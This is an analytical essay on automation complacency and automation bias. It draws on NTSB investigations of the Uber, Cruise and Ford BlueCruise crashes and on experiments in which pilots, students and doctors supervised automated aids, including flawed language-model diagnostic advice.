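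The sensors detected the woman in good time, but whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then predicted her movement partly from how objects of that class usually move. It generally expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane, and it assumed that unknown objects would stay where they were. It therefore never identified her as a single object moving steadily across the road towards the car's path. A correct label might not have been enough either, because the software did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

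Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when the delay began. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe.

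Whether this was a technical defect depends on the part of the sequence being considered. The failure to recognise a pedestrian was a limitation of an unfinished system, and the NTSB regarded such errors as normal in development. The braking logic worked as its designers intended, like the computer in Leveson's chemical reactor example, which froze the controls as programmed. Both designs were unsafe in circumstances that somebody should have considered.

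The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but physical tests by Thatcham Research, a British research centre, gave similar results. In those tests, which used a dummy and a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

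### Tempe: the operator and the company

Video from inside the car shows the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final downward glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that operators used to interact with the system. The tablet's log showed no such activity, and a streaming company's records showed her account playing a television programme throughout the trip.

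To judge whether the driver's inattention mattered, the NTSB worked out what an attentive driver could have done. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 243 feet from where it hit the woman, and needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. Someone watching the road would have had between two and four seconds to notice her and react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that the street lights lit her path well, although the road looks so dark in the car's video that she appears only two seconds before impact.

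The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode without serious trouble. The board called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which psychologists have studied experimentally for decades. It also noted that people monitoring an automated system are less likely to catch its failures the better it performs. On that reasoning, Uber should have expected operators' attention to lapse, and the investigators asked what the company had done about it.

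Uber had removed one of its precautions, a second person in each car. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road while another sat in the passenger seat and noted anything unusual on a laptop. The company then installed the tablet, which made note-taking easier, and gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that this let it run more cars. Operators then sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and they had nobody beside them who might spot a hazard or object if they watched television.

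Uber could have discovered the problem from the cameras that filmed the operator in each car. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible offence. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The company dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the recordings of the operator in the crash, who had received a bonus for her performance a few months earlier.

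Uber, which made these decisions, had over 1,000 people in its self-driving division but no safety department or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. The division required drug tests but carried them out only occasionally. It trained operators to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such people, yet the software it tested made no proper allowance for them. Somebody at Uber therefore knew about the hazard. The case is closer to Kroll and colleagues' view that organisations often know about the dangers that later hurt people than to Perrow's idea of a combination that nobody imagined.

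### What the Tempe verdict says

The board found that the probable cause was the "failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found three contributing factors at Uber, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture": inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate ways to deal with their complacency. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

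The software's repeated misclassification and the one-second delay appear in this statement only indirectly, through Uber's poor assessment of risk. Not naming them makes sense if one accepts that an experimental system will make mistakes and that the company's job is to stop those mistakes from hurting anyone. But a reader who sees only the probable cause would conclude that the operator's carelessness caused the death, and one who also reads the contributing factors would still not learn that the car detected the victim more than five seconds before it hit her.

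The board's ranking of causes reflects who could have prevented this crash in its last seconds, but its six recommendations are all addressed to organisations that could prevent future crashes. None is about punishing or replacing operators. In two of them, the board asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies that test automated cars on public roads, and to evaluate them. In two more, it asked Arizona to vet such companies before they start testing, and in a fifth it asked an association of state vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. Finally, it asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, a formal, company-wide way to identify risks and check that precautions work.

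Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, added a statement that also attributed complacency to Uber's managers, saying that the company dropped the second person partly because the cars had been performing well. This resembles the process Vaughan described at NASA, in which each safe return made a risk look more acceptable. But the NTSB offers weaker evidence for it than Vaughan did. Uber said its reasons were the tablet and the wish to run more cars, and the report does not trace how managers' view of the risk changed.

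Uber's response also hints at which causes its engineers and managers took seriously. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in every car, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also removed the one-second delay, taught the software to remember an object's earlier positions, and set up a separate safety department. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash with newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because Uber made all these changes at about the same time, no one can tell from its later record which helped most.

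### San Francisco: a crash and its aftermath

Investigators listed the operator first among the causes of the Tempe crash, but the Cruise taxi that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 had nobody in the driver's seat. A car with a human driver hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the path of the taxi, which Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was operating. The taxi hit her and stopped, then moved off to pull over and dragged her underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

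Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the car. Exponent's technical annex to the law firm's 2024 report attributes the dragging to the software misclassifying the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a side impact, instead of staying where it was.

Quinn Emanuel's own part of the report is mostly about the days after the crash. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators, but they relied on a video to show it and did not point it out. Technical problems interfered with the video in some meetings. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other things. California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars later that month.

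These failures of candour strongly affected what happened to Cruise, but they cannot have caused the woman's injuries, because they came afterwards. At most they are evidence about the company's habits. Any organisational cause of the dragging must lie earlier, in how Cruise decided what a car should do after a collision and how thoroughly it tested that decision. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, examined that question in a 2024 analysis of the crash. He noted that the outside reports had left safety recommendations out of their scope, and criticised a design that let a car move again after a collision without an accurate picture of what had happened. Outside investigators will mostly find faults in whatever a company asks them to examine, whether they are lawyers reviewing its dealings with regulators or engineers reviewing the car.

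### San Antonio and Philadelphia: two similar crashes

Ford's BlueCruise is a partial driving automation system that steers and controls the car's speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. On approved highways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in this hands-free mode ran into stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. The crashes killed three people, all drivers of the stationary vehicles.

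The first happened on 24 February on a highway in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's screen. In the last five seconds he looked mostly at the screen and only briefly at the road, with a final glance of 0.2 seconds. The car had alerted him to look up 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. Another motorist had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda, which suggests an attentive driver could have done the same. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment.

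The second crash happened on 3 March, at 3.16 a.m., in roadworks in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a state standard of 0.08, and a blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis. A picture taken by the Ford's camera two seconds before the impact shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel.

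### What the Fords allowed

Both cars had a driver monitoring system, a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's head and eyes. It sounded an alert after the driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. Any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore look at the screen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and start again, spending 96 per cent of the time looking away without hearing an alert.

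In San Antonio the system classified the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash, with medium to high confidence. In Philadelphia it did the same with high confidence, because the driver's eyes pointed forwards and the system could not distinguish a phone in her line of sight from the road behind it. In both cases the software worked as Ford had designed it, but it relied on the direction of the driver's gaze over a few seconds, which is a poor measure of attention.

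The cars' ability to stop for stationary vehicles was also limited. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control would not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford chose this because signs and bridges can look like stationary vehicles to the sensors, and braking suddenly for a bridge endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph threshold. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, had no such threshold, but it needed high confidence before it acted. The Philadelphia car registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest possible confidence. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to respond in such conditions.

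Uber's engineers had made a similar trade-off. Both companies reduced false alarms by accepting that their cars would sometimes fail to brake for a real hazard, and both relied on a person to deal with the hazards the car missed. That can be reasonable if the person is watching. But because the design depended on that supervision to be safe, the technical limitation and the human lapse are not separate causes whose contributions can be measured independently.

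Speed made the Philadelphia crash harder to avoid. The Ford had a feature that could adjust its cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it, or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. Roadworks with a lower limit did not by themselves switch off hands-free driving. At 45 mph the driver would have had a clear view of the Elantra for up to 7.9 seconds, compared with about five at the speed she was going. Based on the model's performance in existing tests, the NTSB concluded that the car's warning and braking systems would also have been more likely to help at 45 mph.

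Drivers could turn off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise, and no federal rule prevented this. The NTSB attributes several of the design gaps to a lack of federal guidance on how partial automation should work with a car's other safety features. From September 2029, a new federal standard will require most new cars to have automatic emergency braking. The system must prevent collisions with stationary vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph, and must at least activate at speeds up to about 90 mph. The agency calculated that if a car travelling at 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. Citing a study of American crash data, it put the risk of serious or fatal injury at under 1 per cent at 39 mph, compared with about 76 per cent at 74 mph.

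### Comparing the two Ford verdicts

The board gave each crash its own statement of causes:

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver failed to respond because of distraction, probably from the navigation screen, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving | The driver failed to respond because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably from a phone, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation and misuse of it |
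| First contributing factor | The automation, including emergency braking, could not detect and respond to the stationary vehicle | The driver was going about 27 mph over the limit in roadworks |
| Second contributing factor | The Honda was in the middle lane, possibly because of its driver's impairment | Ford had poorly integrated speed management with the automation, which permitted excessive speed |

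Both statements begin with the driver, as the Tempe statement did, but they treat the technology differently. The San Antonio statement lists the technology's inability to respond to a stationary vehicle as a contributing factor. The Philadelphia statement does not mention it, although the investigators thought both crashes were probably beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle. Only the Philadelphia statement names Ford as a company, possibly because speed mattered much more in that crash and the company's design had permitted that speed.

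Neither statement mentions the driver monitoring system or the lack of federal guidance. According to the findings, the system did not effectively counter distraction, because brief glances reset its timer, and it would have let the Philadelphia driver use her phone without an alert. The Tempe statement, by contrast, did include Arizona's weak oversight. A count of causes based only on the two Ford statements would therefore include no driver monitoring fault and no regulatory failure.

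The NTSB's public announcement (2026) also simplified the findings by emphasising that overreliance on automation had contributed to both crashes. This is accurate, but the formal statement on the Philadelphia crash lists alcohol first. A drunk driver travelling at 72 mph through roadworks might well have hit the Elantra even without automation. The San Antonio crash is therefore stronger evidence of the harm overreliance can cause, because police found no sign that the driver was intoxicated.

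As in Tempe, the new recommendations are addressed to organisations: one to the Department of Transportation, three to NHTSA and two to Ford. They include guidelines for partial automation, better recording of data, and monitoring that adds up short distractions over a longer period. Unlike the Tempe report, the Ford report has no chapter on the company's safety culture. It explains what Ford's engineers chose and some of their reasons, but not who approved the glance timer or whether anyone at Ford had objected to it. The fact that the Ford verdicts don't mention safety culture is therefore weak evidence that Ford's was better than Uber's.

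### What crash investigations can and cannot show

These investigations are valuable because they connect decisions made months apart by people who never met. A record of the Tempe crash limited to the immediate circumstances would show a distracted operator and a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Because investigators could question managers and read company documents, they also found that there was no second operator, that video had gone unwatched and that automatic emergency braking had been disabled. They could then use sight lines, braking tests and simulations to assess whether correcting each problem would have changed the outcome.

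How much an investigation can establish still depends on what data the car saved and who agrees to talk. The San Antonio car's main BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash, and the Philadelphia car's kept only two seconds of data from before the impact, too little to show when a car ahead had swerved and exposed the Elantra. The NTSB interviewed neither Ford driver. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum about two weeks later and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB after a month, so some crashes may never be investigated.

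A more basic limitation is that investigators start from crashes. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the woman died. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving the company's cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB does not report how often an operator noticed a mistake and took over in time. Uber caught 18 operators with phones, but supervisors seldom checked, so it is unclear how common the habit was.

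Without those figures, nobody can say how much a given condition raises the risk. Removing the second operator took away a safeguard and probably made the crash more likely. Estimating how much more likely would require comparing cars with one operator and cars with two over many miles, including trips without incident. The same applies to the San Antonio driver's glances at the screen. Thousands of drivers may look at their screens in the same way every evening and arrive safely, in which case the habit could be dangerous and still very rarely end in a death.

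The NTSB cites one comparison that includes uneventful driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with rates for the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After allowing for other differences, the institute found no lower crash rate with partial automation and concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience. The result is evidence against the idea that partial automation makes driving safer overall, but it does not show how often drivers caught or missed the automation's mistakes.

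## Experiments on people supervising automated systems

Experimenters give people an automated aid, make it fail at chosen moments, and count how many failures they catch as the aid, the workload or the instructions change. These experiments can test what a crash report cannot show, such as what a distracted driver would have done with a less reliable car or with fewer other things to look at. Early studies mostly tested students on simple flight simulators. Recent ones give doctors advice from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

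### Why watching a machine is hard

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that, in chemical works and similar plants, designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the controls and taking over if something goes wrong. Much of this research has since tested that argument.

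Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct.

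Taking over is harder still. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Researchers now call this knowledge situation awareness, and an operator whom an alarm has just summoned does not have it. The operator's skill has probably faded too. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an unpractised one overshoots and corrects, and then cannot tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from the corrections. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal at the moment they have had least practice. (Field researchers have since looked for a similar loss of skill among doctors.)

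People who check AI face a further problem. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person can judge whether a decision looks acceptable but cannot reliably tell whether it is right. Bainbridge calls checking such decisions an impossible task. She also concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

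Bainbridge's paper is an argument and does not measure how often any of this happens. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley supplied terms that experimenters still use. Misuse is relying too much on automation, and disuse is neglecting it when it would help. They also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate part of a job without considering the effect on the people who do the rest. They argue that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse. If they are right, some of the lapses that psychologists measure in operators result from organisational decisions.

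### How a steady record changes attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the founding experiment on complacency in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people did three jobs at once on a computer flight simulator. They steered manually, managed the fuel, and monitored an automated routine that looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed either high or low throughout four 30-minute sessions. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

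After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. The detection rates usually quoted from the experiment are about 33 per cent for constant reliability and 82 per cent for variable reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

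The participants could see the failures when they had nothing else to do, so the failures were not too faint to notice. They missed them when steering and fuel tasks competed for their attention and the automated routine's steady record gave them little reason to check it. The Uber operator in Tempe had seen a similarly steady record. In a later version of the experiment, moving the automated task to the centre of the screen did not help, which is a further reason to doubt a system such as Ford's that judged drivers' attention largely by where they were looking.

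Half-hour sessions are too short to show much loss of skill, and no participant had to take over a task they had not practised for months. The experiment therefore provides evidence about attention and learned trust, but little about Bainbridge's other mechanisms.

### Silence and false instructions

An automated aid can fail by giving no warning or by giving a wrong one. Skitka and two colleagues tested both kinds of failure in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the map and gauge events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes, but that the gauges and map were always right.

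Each student faced 100 events, and the aid failed on 12 of them. On six, it gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed 41 per cent of these events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Psychologists call such misses errors of omission. On the other six, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed it 65 per cent of the time, which psychologists call errors of commission.

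On average, the students thought the aid announced events correctly about 81 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so they had not simply forgotten the warning. They still relied on the aid instead of checking for themselves. Those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but this correlation, in a group of about 40 people, cannot show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

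Professional training does not remove the problem. Aviation Today (2000) described trials in which pilots received a false warning of an engine fire during simulated flights. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that the cockpit had five other indicators of fire. Almost all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they agreed that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

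Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people allocate attention, and that experts are prone to both. Attention cannot be the whole explanation, because studies cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) found that automation bias also appears when people have only one task, and grows as the advice becomes more complicated to check. A doctor who has plenty of time and examines a single scan carefully may still be unable to tell that an AI system's confident answer is wrong.

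### How much of the gain is lost

If people check a machine less as it becomes more reliable, improving the machine could increase the number of errors that get through. That number is the number of cases multiplied by the machine's error rate and by the share of errors that people miss. The table applies the two detection rates from the 1993 experiment to 10,000 cases.

| How often the machine errs | Share of errors people catch | Errors made | Errors that get through |
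|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 cases | 82% | 100 | 18 |
| Once in 1,000 cases | 82% | 10 | 1.8 |
| Once in 1,000 cases | 33% | 10 | 6.7 |
| Once in 200 cases | 33% | 50 | 33.5 |

Making the machine ten times as reliable would cut the errors that get through from 18 to 1.8 if people stayed as alert as before. If they became complacent and caught only a third of its errors, 6.7 would get through, so patients or passengers would still be safer than before, but by less.

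In the last row, the machine makes half as many errors as at first, but almost twice as many get through. The outcome worsens whenever the share of errors that people miss rises by a larger factor than the machine's error rate falls. Here that share rises from 18 to 67 per cent, a factor of about 3.7. If the machine's error rate fell by a factor of more than 5.6, fewer errors would get through than at first even if people stopped checking altogether, because the machine would make fewer than 18 errors in total.

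A more reliable machine can let more errors through if its supervisors were originally very good at catching them. If people originally caught 95 per cent of the errors, five in 10,000 cases would get through. With a machine ten times as reliable and people who catch a third of its errors, 6.7 would get through. In the original example, the gain would also vanish if each remaining error did about 2.7 times as much harm as before.

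These calculations use detection rates from an experiment that compared steady with changing reliability. It did not compare rare errors with common ones, and its automation failed far more often than once in 100 cases, so 33 per cent should not be read as a forecast for a hospital.

In Skitka's experiment, students with the automated aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 out of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If people behaved the same way however often the aid failed, it would do more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five. This assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, but in an aircraft, shutting down a healthy engine may matter more than a dozen late button presses.

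### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

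The higher figure in each pair comes from images with correct advice, which may have helped, so part of each drop could be the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. However, earlier research on older detection software points to harm from bad advice. In one study cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had found without help.

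The advice may not have to come from a machine to have this effect. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the experimenters labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate under either label. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to accept advice, which teaching doctors to be wary of computers would not correct. Skitka's experiment with students cannot resolve this, because it compared an automated aid with no aid, and nobody received the same false instructions from a person.

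Researchers have begun to repeat these tests with language models because the models explain things fluently and can answer almost any question. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

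Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. They put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent for the others. The advice affected these averages even though reading it was optional. About 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

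The average over all six cases understates the effect of wrong advice. If the doctors given flawed recommendations did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they must have put the correct diagnosis first in about 62 per cent of the cases with errors. That is a large fall from 90.5 per cent, but it also means that these doctors ignored or overruled bad advice far more often than the mammography result would suggest.

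Doctors also reject or neglect good advice. In a 2024 trial, 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, a model several generations behind today's. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives their median scores as 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors working without it. Later trials found larger benefits for doctors, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that doctors using the AI still did not reliably outperform the AI alone. Making doctors more suspicious of every recommendation could therefore lead them to accept less bad advice but reject more good advice.

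### Training, second people and accountability

In a follow-up experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied the instructions that students received before using the flight simulator. Some were told only that they could check the aid's directives, and others were told that they must. A third group was also taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. This training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, so the 2010 review's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias was too pessimistic.

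The difference makes sense because someone who has learned to distrust a system's instructions can check each one when it arrives. When the system misses an alert, nothing prompts the person to check, so they would have to check constantly.

The Pakistani doctors' 20 hours of training clearly did not fully protect them. Every doctor in the trial had the training, so the trial could not measure how much it helped.

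Skitka and colleagues also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs were just as likely to miss events when the aid gave no prompt, and just as likely to follow its false instructions. This gives some reason to doubt that a second person is an independent safeguard, since each may expect the other to be watching. Uber may still have lost some protection by removing its second operator, because its two operators had different jobs, whereas both students in a pair monitored the same screen.

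Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots airline-style flight scenarios and told some of them that they would be held accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may be both more careful and more likely to describe themselves as accountable, so the finding gives employers no obvious way to produce the same behaviour. Pilots also tended to remember confirming signals that had never appeared, which is a reason for investigators to be careful with what operators recall after an accident.

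### Explanations, warnings and deciding first

If a model's answer comes with an explanation, a doctor might notice errors in the reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step explanation. The test used mistakes GPT-4 actually made, which makes it more realistic than one with planted errors.

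Radiologists given the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Neither the diagnosis alone nor the list significantly improved accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors find and correct errors.

The study's figures support a more cautious reading. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version in 30.4 per cent of cases and the bare version in 30.6 per cent, so the longer explanation did not make them more sceptical. With the list of five, they adopted the model's wrong first choice 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was also right more often when it produced the step-by-step version (80 per cent of cases, against 75 for the bare diagnosis and 65 for the first item on the list). The step-by-step group remained ahead after one statistical adjustment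 for this difference. In an analysis limited to cases where all three versions were right or all were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant, although this excluded the cases where AI could make the most difference.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosing rare blood diseases often failed to improve on their earlier diagnosis, or did worse, after seeing a misleading answer from a model. Showing them the model's reasoning afterwards did not reduce this effect, but the estimates are extremely imprecise, so a modest benefit remains possible.

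Explanations seem to help mainly when they make an answer quicker to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations increased overreliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the answer took much less effort than solving the problem alone. A drug warning that links to the relevant line of the patient's record is easy to verify, but a list of five plausible diagnoses, each with a confidently worded paragraph, may take longer to check than the case took to read.

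The evidence is better for warnings about a specific answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a rating averaged from the judgements of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

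Because the doctors received both signals together, the trial cannot show which one worked. The traffic light also gave them new information about whether the advice was wrong, so they may have improved without becoming more vigilant. Planted errors may also have made the rating look better than it would in practice. Other models may easily spot a mistake a researcher put into ChatGPT's answer, but be less likely to spot one they would have made themselves.

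Trials that make half the advice wrong also overstate the benefit of any remedy that makes people more suspicious. For example, a general warning might lead doctors to reject 20 more of every 100 wrong recommendations, but also 2 more of every 100 right ones. If half of 100 recommendations are wrong, the warning stops ten bad ones and loses one good one. If only five are wrong, it stops one bad one and loses about two good ones. A warning aimed at individual cases can avoid this if it usually flags the right cases.

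Another approach is to ask people to commit to a decision before they see the system's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces overreliance. Doctors can work this way and still benefit from AI. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* describes, doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. The method takes more time, and it suits diagnosis better than a job such as driving, where there is no single decision to make in advance.

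People may simply wait out a compulsory pause, even though it seems like a simpler version of the same idea. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, reports that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether time pressure worsens automation bias, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. Extra seconds alone may do little to help a doctor who has no easy way to check the AI's answer.

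### Whether complacency is a mistake at all

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a low detection rate does not prove that someone was complacent. A person with several displays to watch has to ration their attention, and it makes sense to look less often at the one that rarely goes wrong. Such a person will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often someone dividing their attention perfectly would look at each display, and find that people looked less often than that.

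Most experiments did not do this. Skitka's students might even have been right to rely on the aid, because it raised their total score. Nobody had told them how much a missed gauge mattered compared with poor steering, so there was no agreed standard for what an ideal monitor would do.

Some of the results are still hard to explain as a sensible trade of attention between tasks. If people looked away from the gauges to concentrate on other work, they should have done that work better, but Skitka found no significant difference in steering between students with and without the aid. Nor did the students with the aid find the experiment easier or report putting in less effort. In the 1993 experiment, some of the people with constant automation had a routine that stayed at the low level of reliability throughout, so an ideal monitor would have had good reason to keep watching it. These results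 suggest that people looked less often than they should have, but they don't prove it, because none of them directly measures how often anyone looked.

The objection does not change the arithmetic above, because a missed error can cause harm whatever the reason for it. It matters more for assigning responsibility. A nurse who checks monitors less often on an understaffed ward may be making the best use of too little time, and calling that complacency would hide the hospital's share of the responsibility.

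### From half an hour to months of work

Laboratory tasks may exaggerate automation bias because participants have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI that explains its output, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs and gave them unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. Studies in which experts did a version of their normal work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. The mammography experiment is a large exception, since its participants were radiologists reading the kind of images they see at work.

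Experiments could also understate how much people over-rely on automated systems. Researchers have to plant many errors to get enough data from a short session: 12 in 100 events for Skitka's students, 12 in 40 mammograms for the radiologists, and 3 in 6 cases for the doctors in Pakistan. Someone who uses a good tool at work may go for weeks without noticing an error. If a steady record builds trust, that person is likely to trust the tool more than any participant trusted the experimental one. They may also have lost some of the skill needed to notice its errors.

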